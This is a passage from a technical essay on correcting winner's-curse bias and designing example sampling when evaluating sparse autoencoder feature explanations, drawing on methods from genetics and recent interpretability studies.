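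These figures treat both the true scores and the noise as normal, which is doubtful near the top of a scale that ends at 1. A beta distribution, a standard model for shares between 0 and 1, avoids this problem. With the same mean and standard deviation, the correction for a given score is the same, so an observed 0.95 still becomes 0.89. But the beta distribution has a shorter upper tail, so the normal approximation overestimates how high the best score is likely to be. Under the beta distribution, the best of the 200 scores would average only 0.91, and its shrunken estimate would be 0.86.

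In practice the researcher has to estimate the true mean and spread from all 200 scores. Subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance gives an estimate of the variance of the true scores. With 200 features, sampling error could put the factor between about 0.69 and 0.79, and the estimate for the best feature between 0.87 and 0.90. With only five or ten features, the factor would be little better than a guess.

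If every feature has the same number of examples, shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged. Otherwise each feature needs its own shrinkage factor, as in the version Berman and colleagues use for experiments. With a factor of 0.38, a rare feature that scores 0.95 on 20 examples has an estimate of 0.80. A common feature that scores 0.92 on 400 examples has an estimate of 0.90, so it now ranks above the rare one.

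### Scoring the winner again

Retesting the top-scoring feature on a fresh sample corrects for the winner's curse without any assumption about the other features. Scoring 200 features on 100 examples takes 20,000 judgements, and retesting the winner on 400 new examples adds 2 percent. If the feature's true score is 0.89, the new score has a standard error of 0.016. The new score is unbiased as long as the researcher reports it regardless of its value. Retesting ten features and publishing only the best result would reintroduce the winner's curse on a smaller scale.

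Without new examples, the researcher can split the old ones, choosing the feature on 50 and estimating its score on the other 50. This removes the bias but makes the choice worse and the estimate less precise. The chosen feature's true score would average 0.87 instead of 0.89, and its estimate would have a standard error of 0.048. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, describe the same two drawbacks in genetics, where they are the main reason for correcting estimates without a split. Geneticists have to recruit more people to get more data, but interpretability researchers can usually run the model on more text.

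In cross-fitting, the researcher chooses on one half of the data and estimates on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. Both halves often lead to the same choice in an experiment with two treatments, but with 200 features they will often lead to different ones. When the choices differ, the average describes how well the selection procedure works, not any one feature.

A researcher who has a fresh sample can still use the first score. Suppose the winner scores 0.95 on the original 100 examples and 0.87 on 100 new ones. The simple average, 0.91, is too high because half of it comes from the selected score. Shrinking this average toward the mean of the other features, with a factor of 0.86 for 200 examples, gives 0.88, but this relies on estimates of those features' mean and spread. *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios* (Bowden and Dudbridge, 2009) derives a combined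 estimate for genetic studies that is unbiased without modeling the spread of the other effects. It corrects the first estimate for selection by rank and significance, and is more precise than the fresh sample alone.

### Tweedie's formula

Shrinkage towards the mean can go too far if a few features really are exceptional. Tweedie's formula allows for this by using the whole distribution of observed scores:

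E[μ | z] = z + σ² d/dz log m(z)

Here *z* is the observed score, μ is the true score, σ² is the noise variance and m(z) is the density of observed scores across all features. Robbins first reported the formula in 1956, and Efron examined it as a correction for selection bias in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). These methods are called *empirical Bayes* because they estimate from the data what a Bayesian would assume beforehand.

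The derivation is short. Let g(μ) be the distribution of true scores and φ_σ the normal density with standard deviation σ. Then

m(z) = ∫ φ_σ(z − μ) g(μ) dμ

Differentiating φ_σ(z − μ) with respect to *z* multiplies it by −(z − μ)/σ². Dividing the resulting integral by m(z) turns it into an average over the true scores that could have produced *z*:

m′(z) / m(z) = −(z − E[μ | z]) / σ²

The left side is the derivative of log m(z), so rearranging gives the formula. The unknown *g* no longer appears, which is why the observed scores are enough.

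The correction is large where the density falls steeply, because many more slightly worse features could have reached *z* by good luck than slightly better ones could have fallen to it by bad luck. If the observed scores are normally distributed, the formula reduces to the shrinkage rule used for the 200 features.

Suppose instead that ten of the 200 features respond to a single word and have true scores of 0.95, while the other 190 are as before. With the same noise, a feature that scores 0.95 has about an 81 percent chance of being one of the ten. Its expected true score is 0.94, rather than 0.89. Tweedie's formula would give this answer if the researcher knew m(z) exactly.

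With real data, the estimate of m(z) is least reliable in the upper tail, where the winners are. Forde and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to count the scores in narrow bins, fit a smooth curve to the counts and take its slope. With 200 features, the slope near the top depends on a handful of scores. One fix they tested makes the curve for log m(z) straight beyond the tenth-largest score. For a few hundred features, simple shrinkage is probably safer unless a plot of the scores shows a separate group at the top. Tweedie's formula becomes more attractive with tens of thousands of features, which automated interpretation can supply.

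### Correcting for a cut-off

Some researchers report every feature that scores above a cut-off. *Conditional likelihood* corrects each of those scores by allowing for the fact that it had to pass. For a cut-off *c*, the likelihood of a true score μ is

L(μ) = φ((z − μ)/σ) / (σ [1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ)])

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The numerator measures how well μ explains the observed score, and the denominator includes the chance that a feature with true score μ would pass. The estimate is the μ that makes L(μ) largest.

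This method needs only the score, its noise and the cut-off, so a reader could apply it to a published feature without seeing the unpublished ones. In genetics, *Genetic architecture and biology of youth-onset type 2 diabetes* uses a version with two cut-offs, one for positive effects and one for negative ones.

Near the cut-off, however, the method can give extreme answers. If the cut-off is 0.90 and each score comes from 100 examples, the method corrects a score of 0.95 to 0.93, but a score of 0.91 to 0.71. A feature with a true score of 0.71 would hardly ever pass, but if it did, its observed score would probably be just above 0.90, so 0.71 fits the observed 0.91 well. Shrinkage also accounts for how rarely such a feature would pass, which the likelihood does not, and it corrects 0.95 to 0.89 and 0.91 to 0.86.

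No formula can remove the bias completely using only a score that passed. Xu, Craiu and Sun (2011), in *Bayesian Methods to Overcome the Winner’s Curse in Genetic Studies*, prove this for normal data. Measured in standard errors, the average overstatement is

φ(c − μ) / (1 − Φ(c − μ))

An unbiased estimator would have to subtract a correction whose average equals the average overestimate for every possible μ. Such a correction would be zero for every score above the cut-off and infinitely large at the cut-off itself, so no usable estimator is unbiased.

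Methods that reduce the bias can also make estimates much more variable. Xu and colleagues cite a method from genetics, used to plan follow-up studies, whose sample-size estimates ranged from about 500 to about 100,000 people when the correct size was 1,261. Their own method adds a prior probability that the selected effect is zero. A similar prior for features could account for the possibility that an explanation does no better than guessing.

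Conditional likelihood does better in other settings. Zhong and Prentice (2008) designed estimators for studies that test all variants on some people and then only the promising ones on the rest. According to Forde and colleagues, the best of these estimators was nearly unbiased unless the study had very little chance of detecting the effect. *Correcting "winner's curse" in odds ratios from genomewide association findings* (2010) applied a bias correction to published results for several diseases, including breast cancer and type 2 diabetes, and the corrected results agreed substantially with later replications.

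### Bootstrap correction

The bootstrap estimates the overstatement by repeating the selection on resampled data. *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis* describes the version usually used in genetics. Researchers draw people at random with replacement, run the whole scan on them, and select variants as before. They then compare each selected variant's estimate in that sample with its estimate among the people left out.

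For features, the researcher would resample each feature's test passages, rank the features again and note the winner. A simple version takes the winner's score in the resample and subtracts the same feature's score in the original data. The average difference over many resamples estimates how much the original winner's score is overstated, and the researcher subtracts that average from the score. This can also handle selection rules that have no simple formula, such as "the best feature that fires on at least 0.1 percent of tokens", because the computer applies the rule to each resample.

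The ordinary bootstrap has trouble with near-ties, because it treats every gap between the original scores as real, including those that come from noise. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, who correct the rankings of language models on public benchmarks, reduce this problem with smaller resamples. For *N* tasks they draw only *m*, usually about N^0.9, and calculate

correction = √(m/N) × average of (winner's score in the resample − its original score)

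Smaller resamples are noisier, so the original gaps between candidates have less influence on which one wins. Multiplying by √(m/N) then scales the result back to the noise level of the full sample.

In the 200-feature example, the true average overstatement is 0.063. Under the same normal approximation, the ordinary bootstrap would subtract 0.056 on average, slightly too little. The second method, with resamples of 63 passages instead of 100, would subtract 0.067, slightly too much. Either correction would leave a much smaller average error than no correction.

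Xu and colleagues resample whole tasks because every model on a leaderboard attempts the same tasks, so a hard task lowers many scores at once. Features usually have their own activating passages, so researchers can resample each feature's passages separately. If several features share test passages, resampling should keep all the results for each shared passage together.

### Intervals for a winner

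A corrected score also needs an interval that allows for the selection. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed a method for this, which Hoff and Tokdar describe. It treats the runner-up's score *x* as a cut-off that the winner's score *y* had to exceed. If *Y* is a new score for a feature with true score θ, the ends of a 95 percent interval are the two values of θ for which

P(Y > y | θ) / P(Y > x | θ) = 0.025 and 0.975

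The corrected interval depends heavily on the gap between the top two scores. For a score of 0.95 on 100 examples, the ordinary interval runs from 0.86 to the maximum of 1. The corrected interval starts at 0.78 if the runner-up scored 0.90, but at 0.17 if the runner-up scored 0.94. That lower limit is far below the score expected from guessing, so the interval is almost uninformative.

Hoff and Tokdar prove that any interval that keeps its stated coverage for each possible winner, whatever the true scores are, must have infinite expected width. Intervals can be narrower if their coverage only has to hold on average over which feature wins. In Hoff and Tokdar's school example, a county superintendent might accept average coverage, but the staff of the school named as underperforming would care about the error rate when their own school is selected. Similarly, average coverage would suit a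 study that routinely reports each SAE's best feature, but a safety case that depends on one named feature needs coverage that holds when that feature is selected.

Andrews and colleagues' hybrid method limits the width of the corrected interval by combining it with a wider one that covers all candidates at once. With the settings that Berman and colleagues use, extended to 200 features, the hybrid interval's lower end could not fall more than 4.2 standard errors below the winner's score, or below 0.76 for a score of 0.95. Scoring the winner on a fresh sample works better, and the ordinary interval then needs no correction for selection. If the winner scores 0.89 on 400 new examples, that interval runs from 0.86 to 0.92.

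### Which corrections work in genetics?

Forde and colleagues compared the methods on body mass index, height and type 2 diabetes, using data from about 333,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They split the people into two halves, corrected the estimates from one half and evaluated them against the other, then swapped the halves. The table shows the mean squared error, multiplied by 100,000, for variants that passed the usual significance threshold. FIQT adjusts each p-value for the number of tests and converts it back into an effect size.

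| Method | BMI, first half | BMI, second half | Height, first half | Height, second half | Diabetes, first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 65 | 148 | 142 | 206 | 641 |
| Conditional likelihood (combined version) | 108 | 103 | 355 | 303 | 903 |
| Empirical Bayes (shape-constrained) | 33 | 58 | 116 | 141 | 719 |
| Bootstrap | 33 | 57 | 111 | 148 | 1,964 |
| FIQT | 39 | 56 | 115 | 149 | 2,390 |

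Conditional likelihood was usually worse than no correction. Forde and colleagues attribute similar failures in their simulations to extra variance and to overcorrection near the threshold. The feature that fell from 0.91 to 0.71 is an example of such overcorrection. The other three methods performed similarly and clearly helped with body mass index and height, where the bootstrap reduced the error by about 40 percent on average.

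For the first half of the diabetes data, every correction made the estimates worse. Only 31 variants passed the threshold, and because neighbouring variants tend to occur together, they may have represented only one or two separate signals. By chance, nearly all had larger effects in the second half. Forde and colleagues suggest having at least 30 independent significant signals before relying on empirical Bayes, the bootstrap or FIQT.

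That number comes from genome scans and may not be right for features, but the reason for it still applies. An SAE may have many features that respond to nearly the same thing, and if they share test passages, their scores will rise and fall together. Two hundred such features give less information about noise and spread than 200 unrelated ones.

FIQT is also a poor fit for features. It shrinks effects towards zero, which is close to the true effect of most gene variants. The equivalent for a detection score would be 0.5, the result of guessing, but most features score well above that, so their average score is a better target.

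### Corrections for AI scores

Three studies from 2026 show when correction helps. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments in which the winner's lead ranged from zero to large, and no method was best throughout. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were equally good, but the uncorrected estimate did best when one was far ahead, because there was little bias to remove and every correction added noise.

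The right method also depends on the aim. For choosing the best option, it is better to use all the data without the correction, because splitting the data makes picking the wrong one more likely. A researcher choosing a feature for a monitoring tool would therefore compare candidates on the full set of examples, then use a fresh sample to estimate how well the chosen feature works.

Xu and colleagues tested their bootstrap on 14 benchmarks by ranking models on half the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The top model's score was too high by an average of 2.38 percentage points, and the correction reduced the average error to 0.73 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, they estimate that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2 percent was too high by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

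A correction can reduce average bias much more than it reduces the error in individual estimates. In a simulation with known true scores, the correction reduced the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error (root mean squared) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55. Xu and colleagues also warn that the method may overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise.

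Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study repeated selection on the same test. A language model rewrites its own instructions, tries four new versions at a time and keeps the best if it beats the current one. After up to 20 rounds on the same 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 other items. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When the model started from instructions that were already good, loops with 16 items showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on the other items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

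A pipeline that keeps revising a feature's explanation to raise its detection score could overstate the improvement, and the formulas for a single selection would only partly correct this. In Hu and Tang's experiments on repeated revision, a model of selection noise predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points for changes accepted in the first round with 16 items, close to the actual 9.1. The model did not describe later rounds, because the current version's score was already partly due to luck on those same items. Shrinking every accepted gain removed most of the overstatement on average across 151 runs, but errors of up to 8.5 points remained in individual settings.

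Scoring the first and last versions of the instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, so confirming a small improvement would take a few hundred items. Stricter rules for accepting changes did not produce better instructions over whole runs.

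### What no correction can restore

All of these methods correct a noisy score, but the corrected score still applies only to the kind of example tested. Xu and colleagues note this limit for leaderboards, where an adjusted score describes only the population of tasks that the benchmark represents. Similarly, if an explanation is tested only on top examples, its corrected score measures only how well it fits top examples.

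For the A/B feature, the label "B" fits about 90 percent of top examples but only 1 percent of all firings. If a researcher took the top 40 examples from each of 100 new corpora of the same size, the label's score over those 4,000 examples would have almost no noise. The shrinkage factor would then be close to 1, so the correction would leave the score at about 0.9.

No estimator that uses only the top examples can solve this. A second feature could have exactly the same top examples, but with weaker firings that are also all B. Any formula would then get the same data for both features and give the same answer, although the correct answers are 1 percent for the first and nearly 100 percent for the second. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to sample some of the weaker firings.

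These methods also cannot distinguish the part of an activation due to the concept from the part due to the context, because they rely on an estimate of measurement noise, and activations have almost none.

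## How should examples be sampled and findings reported?

A few examples that activate a feature more weakly can show that its label is wrong. Measuring how wrong it is takes more planning, because the best sample depends on the *target quantity*, the number the researcher wants to estimate.

### Matching the sample to the question

For the label "B" on the A/B feature, a researcher might want to know what share of all firings fit the label, which describes a typical firing. If stronger firings matter more, the share of summed activation that comes from fitting firings may be a better target. Someone setting an alarm needs to know what share of the firings above the alarm's threshold fit the label. The table compares five ways of choosing 40 examples.

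| Way of choosing 40 examples | Expected number showing B | What their plain share estimates |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all firings | 0.4 | Share of firings (1%) |
| Four from each tenth of the ranking | 0.4 | Share of firings (1%) |
| At random, in proportion to activation | 1.2 | Share of summed activation (3%) |
| Eight from each of five activation bands | 16 | Average of the bands' shares (40%) |
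| The strongest 40 | 36 | Share of the strongest firings (89%) |

Sampling by decile guarantees a range of activation strengths, which is why EleutherAI used it in an early version of detection scoring, with five examples from each decile and twenty random inactive ones. But with 40 examples, decile sampling will usually miss a pattern as rare as B, as random sampling does.

Activation bands find B easily, because they take as many examples from the thin upper end as from the crowded lower end.

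| Activation | Expected firings | Share that are pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 94,703 | 0.7% |
| 3–6 | 4,916 | 5% |
| 6–9 | 319 | 27% |
| 9–12 | 43 | 73% |
| Above 12 | 19 | 97% |

The plain average of these shares is 40 percent, forty times the true figure. To recover the share of all firings, the researcher weights each band by its count:

p̂ = Σ (N_h / N) p̂_h

Here N_h is the number of firings in band *h*, N is the total, and p̂_h is the share of the band's sampled examples that fit the label. In the A/B feature, the lowest band contributes 0.63 percentage points, the second 0.23, and the other three together 0.14, for a total of 1 percent. The counts need no extra labelling, since the network has already computed every activation.

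If the researcher samples n_h examples from each band at random, the standard error is

SE = √( Σ (N_h / N)² p_h (1 − p_h) / n_h )

With eight examples per band, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 40 examples drawn at random from all firings. Sampling equally from each band does worse because only eight of the 40 examples come from the lowest band, which contains 95 percent of the firings. The best split for this target would take about 35 examples from the lowest band and nearly all the rest from the second, but it would only reduce the standard error to 1.4 points.

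Small samples can also make the formula far too optimistic. The researcher has to use p̂_h in place of the unknown p_h, and about 95 percent of the time the eight examples from the lowest band will include no B. The formula then uses a share of exactly zero for that band, although finding none in eight is compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a true share of up to 31 percent. Estimating the overall share therefore requires many weakly activating examples, or at least a reported upper limit.

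Sampling equally from each band is better for showing how a label's fit changes with activation. The researcher can reuse the judgements for another target by changing the weights. For an alarm set at 6, weighting the top three bands by their counts gives 36 percent as the share of examples that fit the label, whereas the plain average of the three bands is 66 percent.

*Importance sampling* extends this idea to individual inputs. The researcher draws each input *x* with any known probability q(x), and then gives it the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability in the population of interest. The weighted average of any quantity *h* comes out right because

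Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x) = Σ p(x) h(x)

as long as q(x) is above zero for every input where p(x)h(x) is not equal to zero. To estimate B's share of summed activation, for example, a researcher can draw firings in proportion to their activation. The weights then cancel, and the plain share of the sample is the estimate. For the A/B feature, this gives the same precision as random sampling with about a sixth as many examples.

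Sampling weights are easy to forget when a sample was first drawn to write an explanation. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) sorts a feature's activations into 20 bins and draws 100 examples, giving each activation in a bin of *n* a weight of 1/n^0.9. A bin with 10,000 times as many activations as another is then only about 2.5 times as likely to supply the first example. This gives the explainer a varied set, but counting patterns in it without correcting for the weights would greatly overstate how often the rare, strong ones occur.

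### Choosing which images people label

Good sampling saves the most money when people do the scoring. Correlation over all inputs was one of the few scores to pass both sanity checks by Oikarinen and colleagues, but measuring it directly means labelling every input. In a follow-up on image classifiers, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimated it from a small sample. For *N* images, the correlation is

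ρ = (1/N) Σ a_i c_i

where a_i is the neuron's activation on image *i* and c_i records whether the image contains the concept. Both are standardised, meaning that the researchers subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. The network supplies all the activations, so only the concept labels cost money.

Uniform sampling wastes most of that money. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, 50 per class. If the explanation names one class, 91 percent of random 90-image samples will contain no image of that class.

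The ideal rule would draw each image in proportion to |a_i c_i|, the size of its contribution to the correlation. If all the contributions had the same sign, every weighted value would then be identical and a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can follow this rule, since it requires the labels in advance. The study therefore replaced them with guesses ĉ_i from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text:

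q_i ∝ |a_i ĉ_i + 0.001|

The small constant is there to keep every image's probability above zero. After people had labelled the *n* selected images, the researchers used the weights 1/(N q_i) to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the labels, and then the correlation:

ρ̂ = (1/n) Σ a_i c_i / (N q_i)

They tested the rule in a simulation that treated ImageNet's labels as correct, and in a small study with paid workers. The study covered five neurons with clear concepts, such as lizards, and nine workers labelled each of 300 images. In both tests, the rule needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to reach a similar error. Sampling by squared activation, which needs no second model, did worse than the rule but much better than uniform sampling.

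The workers gave the wrong label about 13 percent of the time. For a class with 50 images among 50,000, that error rate would produce about 6,500 false positives and only 44 true ones. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the ratings with Bayes' rule. If *k* of *m* workers say that the concept is present, the error rate is η and the prior probability is π, then

P(present) = π(1 − η)^k η^(m−k) / [π(1 − η)^k η^(m−k) + (1 − π) η^k (1 − η)^(m−k)]

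If two workers both say yes, the probability that the concept is present is only 31 percent with a prior of 0.01, but 98 percent with a prior of 0.5. The researchers took each image's prior from SigLIP and reached a similar accuracy at about a fifth of the cost of the other methods. Bayes' rule with a prior of 0.01 for every image did about as well as a majority vote, so most of the saving came from SigLIP's priors.

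The main study used two workers per image and 90 images per explanation. At 0.4 cents a label, that is $0.72 for each neuron-explanation pair, or $720 for 1,000 pairs. The researchers estimate that the same accuracy would have cost $108,000 without the two methods, or 150 times as much (30 × 5). A summary of the 2026 published version, *Beyond Top Activations*, gives a smaller reduction of about 40-fold, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160.

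An estimate at this price is still rough. In the test with five neurons, the expected error was about 12 percent of the true correlation when using SigLIP's priors and 16 percent when using the uniform prior.

The 1,000 pairs covered five explanation methods and 100 random neurons in each of two classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). The table gives the average correlations.

| Method | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT, uniform prior | ViT, SigLIP prior |
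|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, although the study limited it to one concept per neuron. It is the only one of the five methods that fits the whole range of activations, which the researchers think is why it did best. They also think MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use language models, often gave explanations too specific to fit weaker activations.

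The evidence for the ranking is weaker than the evidence for the sampling method, partly because the evaluation used SigLIP to choose the images and supply the priors, and this version of Linear Explanations also used it to write the explanations. With a uniform prior, which doesn't depend on SigLIP, the lead shrinks to 0.02 on ResNet-50 and 0.03 on the ViT, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02 on each average.

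The same approach should work for SAE features in language models, with a language model that takes little compute in place of SigLIP, but this study does not test it there. The main risk is that this model wrongly rules out an input. That input then has a tiny probability of selection and a huge weight, so a few such inputs can make the estimate unstable.

### Keeping several patterns in view

A good sample may contain several patterns, and an explainer that has to write one sentence may describe only the most common one or merge them into one vague description. One remedy is to sort the examples into groups and describe each group separately.

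In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 percent of a unit's activation distribution. A second model turns each excerpt into a vector, and a clustering algorithm divides the vectors into five groups. A language model then describes each group from its 20 strongest excerpts.

Widening the sample from the top 40 to the top 1 percent would help with the A/B feature. Its 1,000 strongest firings are about 80 percent A and 20 percent B, so the sample would include plenty of examples of both patterns. The wider sample would still miss any pattern that occurs only at lower activations.

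Kopf and colleagues scored each description by having a language model write text to fit it, then measuring how often this text activated the unit more strongly than control text did. A score of 0.5 is chance level.

| Units | Best of five descriptions | Average of the five | Earlier method, one description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
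| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Picking the best of five descriptions after scoring them can inflate the neuron scores in the first column, an effect known as the winner's curse. In a control experiment, Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, and the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as the earlier method's single description. The fair comparison is therefore 0.85 for the neurons' own descriptions against 0.65 for the mismatched ones, which is still a clear gain. The average description was no better than the earlier method's, and SAE features did not benefit. One possible reason is that the method ranks 512-token excerpts by their average activation, which dilutes a feature that fires on only one or two tokens.

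Golimblevskaia and colleagues group examples by what caused the activation rather than by topic. For each example that activates a transcoder feature, their method, CircuitLens, lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most, then groups examples whose lists overlap. The explainer receives only the contributing tokens and the most active token, describes each group, then combines the descriptions. This addresses part of the winner's curse within an activation, since it shows which parts of the context raised it.

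For one feature in Gemma 2 2B, the active words in each group had something in common, but no general pattern was visible. The contributing tokens, which included "the", "this", "former" and "latter", revealed that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned. Several groups can thus share one underlying pattern, so the number of groups does not measure how many meanings a feature has. Features averaged 1.05 groups in the first layer, 4.5 in layer 7 and about 3 in layers 12 and 21.

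CircuitLens does not yet show whether sampling the whole distribution gives better explanations. Its best-scoring descriptions came from the strongest activations in a dataset of 2.3 billion tokens. Descriptions based on the whole distribution used only 24 million tokens but were still competitive, sometimes beating simpler methods that used the larger dataset. Because the sampling and the amount of data changed together, the comparison cannot separate their effects. The method needs a moderate amount of compute, about 5 GPU-hours for one pass over the 24 million tokens and about 8 more to analyse 1,000 features.

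### Testing the edges of an explanation

Random inactive passages rarely show that an explanation is too broad, because few of them come close to fitting it. Researchers have therefore started to test explanations on *near-misses*, inputs that resemble the activating ones but should leave the feature inactive. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) finds them by searching for similar sentences. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction is active.

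A test with near-misses also needs weights if its result is to describe ordinary text. For example, the feature discussed earlier fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and the corpus has 1,000 such cases and 9,000 other uses of "stop". In a test with 50 passages of each kind, half of the passages that fit the explanation "stop" would activate the feature. Weighting the two kinds by their counts in the corpus gives the correct figure for the corpus, 10 percent.

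Some recent tools write their own test cases. In Han, Xu and colleagues' *SAGE* (2025), one language model proposes explanations from strongly activating text, a second writes text to test them, a third examines the resulting activations, and a fourth accepts, rejects or refines each explanation. The agent in *From Input to Output* works in a similar loop and scores each explanation by how many of the texts that should activate the feature do so and how many near-misses leave it inactive. The harmonic mean of these two scores was 91.4 percent across 100 features, compared with 78.3 percent for SAGE. Both used just under 0.8 million tokens per feature. A general coding agent with no budget limit reached 94.0 percent on 25 features, but used 13.3 million tokens per feature.

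The agent revised its explanations for up to ten rounds using this same score, so part of its result may be the kind of luck that Hu and Tang measured in repeated selection. It therefore helps to know how many attempts an agent made. The workflow in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) keeps a running count of the hypotheses it has tested and a record of rejections.

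A more basic problem with written tests is that they don't measure how many of a feature's natural firings a label leaves out. Suppose an agent tests the label "B" on the A/B feature. The texts it writes to show B would activate the feature, and its near-misses would not, unless one happened to contain A. The label could score close to 100 percent while fitting 1 percent of the feature's natural firings. Measuring the share it misses requires a sample of those firings.

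*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a test that would catch this error. The test sorts documents into quantile bins by a feature's highest activation in each, with a separate bin for documents where the feature is inactive. A language model reads the feature's description and predicts which bin each of 50 documents came from. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true bins. Almost every activating document for the A/B feature would show A, so a model relying on the label "B" would place most of them in the inactive bin.

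Near-misses can also challenge a claim about what a feature represents. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examine features selected for firing more on reasoning text than on other text. Such features may only track words that often accompany reasoning. The researchers therefore inject tokens into non-reasoning text to see whether the tokens alone activate the feature, and they use a language model to search for counterexamples.

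### What people notice in a spread sample

People catch some failures that automatic scores miss. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows 20 examples of a feature, five from each quarter of its activation distribution, beside explanations from three language models. Three interpretability researchers used it to sort the 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B into categories such as "well explained" and "noisy" (no coherent pattern in the examples). Each judged 138 to 168 cases by hand in about two hours, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest.

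The team compared the results with a reference set of 233 features that one member had labelled with help from a language model. A baseline that used only automatic scores and thresholds correctly classified 10 percent of the noisy features and misclassified 58 percent of them as well explained. In their sessions, the three experts correctly classified 67 to 87 percent of the noisy features, but only 55 to 75 percent of the well-explained ones, compared with 84 percent for the baseline.

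Extending the judgements automatically worked poorly. The experts' own labels had F1 scores, averaged over categories, between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's had scores between 0.23 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect. The scores probably understate accuracy on a typical feature, because the tool was designed to send ambiguous features to the experts, so the reference set contains many hard cases. Even so, the results support reading a modest random sample carefully over labelling every feature automatically.

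The order of reading may matter too. One expert read the summary of the machine explanations before the examples, and later changed three labels to "well explained" after finding looser matches. The other two experts formed their own view first and made no such changes. Kim and colleagues recommend showing the examples first.

### A short protocol

These steps are for researchers who want to publish a claim about a feature. Experiments directly support some of the steps, while others are based only on statistical reasoning.

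| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| State the target quantity before drawing examples | Statistics alone |
| Write the explanation from one set of documents and score it on another | Statistics; already in use |
| Show the explainer both top examples and ordinary firings | Partly tested: each kind alone fails on some features |
| Score on real firings from every activation band, weighted by band counts | Statistics alone for bands; importance sampling tested on image classifiers |
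| Include random inactive inputs and near-misses | Tested: common scores often miss explanations that are too broad |
| Repeat the test with new draws of examples | Tested: scores and rankings change between draws |
| Repeat it on a second corpus | Tested: labels can change with the dataset |
| Print each band's count beside the examples on display | Statistics alone |

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* combines several of these steps. It uses separate sets of articles for writing and scoring explanations, each with about 500,000 tokens. The explainer gets up to ten top examples and five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. Using both makes sense because top examples can be too narrow, while a broad sample alone can lead to a vague explanation. Scoring uses up to 50 activating examples from across the quartiles, 50 random inactive examples and up to 50 near-misses.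 Two language models each write explanations and test the other's.

If a researcher picked a feature for its high score, the published score should come from passages that weren't used to pick it. If no such passages are available, the researcher can shrink the original score toward the average across features. Any second corpus used to test a claim about the feature should contain the kind of text that the claim covers.

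For reporting, van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*:

- the corpus, with its name, size and type of text
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them, such as ten from the strongest 100
- the number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability, either the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) or the overlap between top-ranked features

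They also suggest that, before using scores to compare SAEs, researchers repeat the evaluation with one choice varied, preferably the draw of examples because that takes the fewest resources. Scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the top-ranked features overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. None of the four scores in their experiments reached that ICC across draws, though scores from longer tests might. A score that passes may still describe only the top examples.

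The arguments about sampling are reasons to add to the checklist the scorer's name and version, the source of the inactive inputs, the number of firings in each activation band, and the number of features left out. The number left out can be large. On Apertus-8B, requiring ten activating examples per feature removed 51 percent of the features, and the remaining features will tend to fire more often.

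Most of this is cheap when a language model does the scoring. Five draws of 150 passages require 750 judgements per feature, which would cost a few cents at the prices Paulo and colleagues give for detection. Agents that write their own tests cost much more, so they suit a few features that an important claim depends on.
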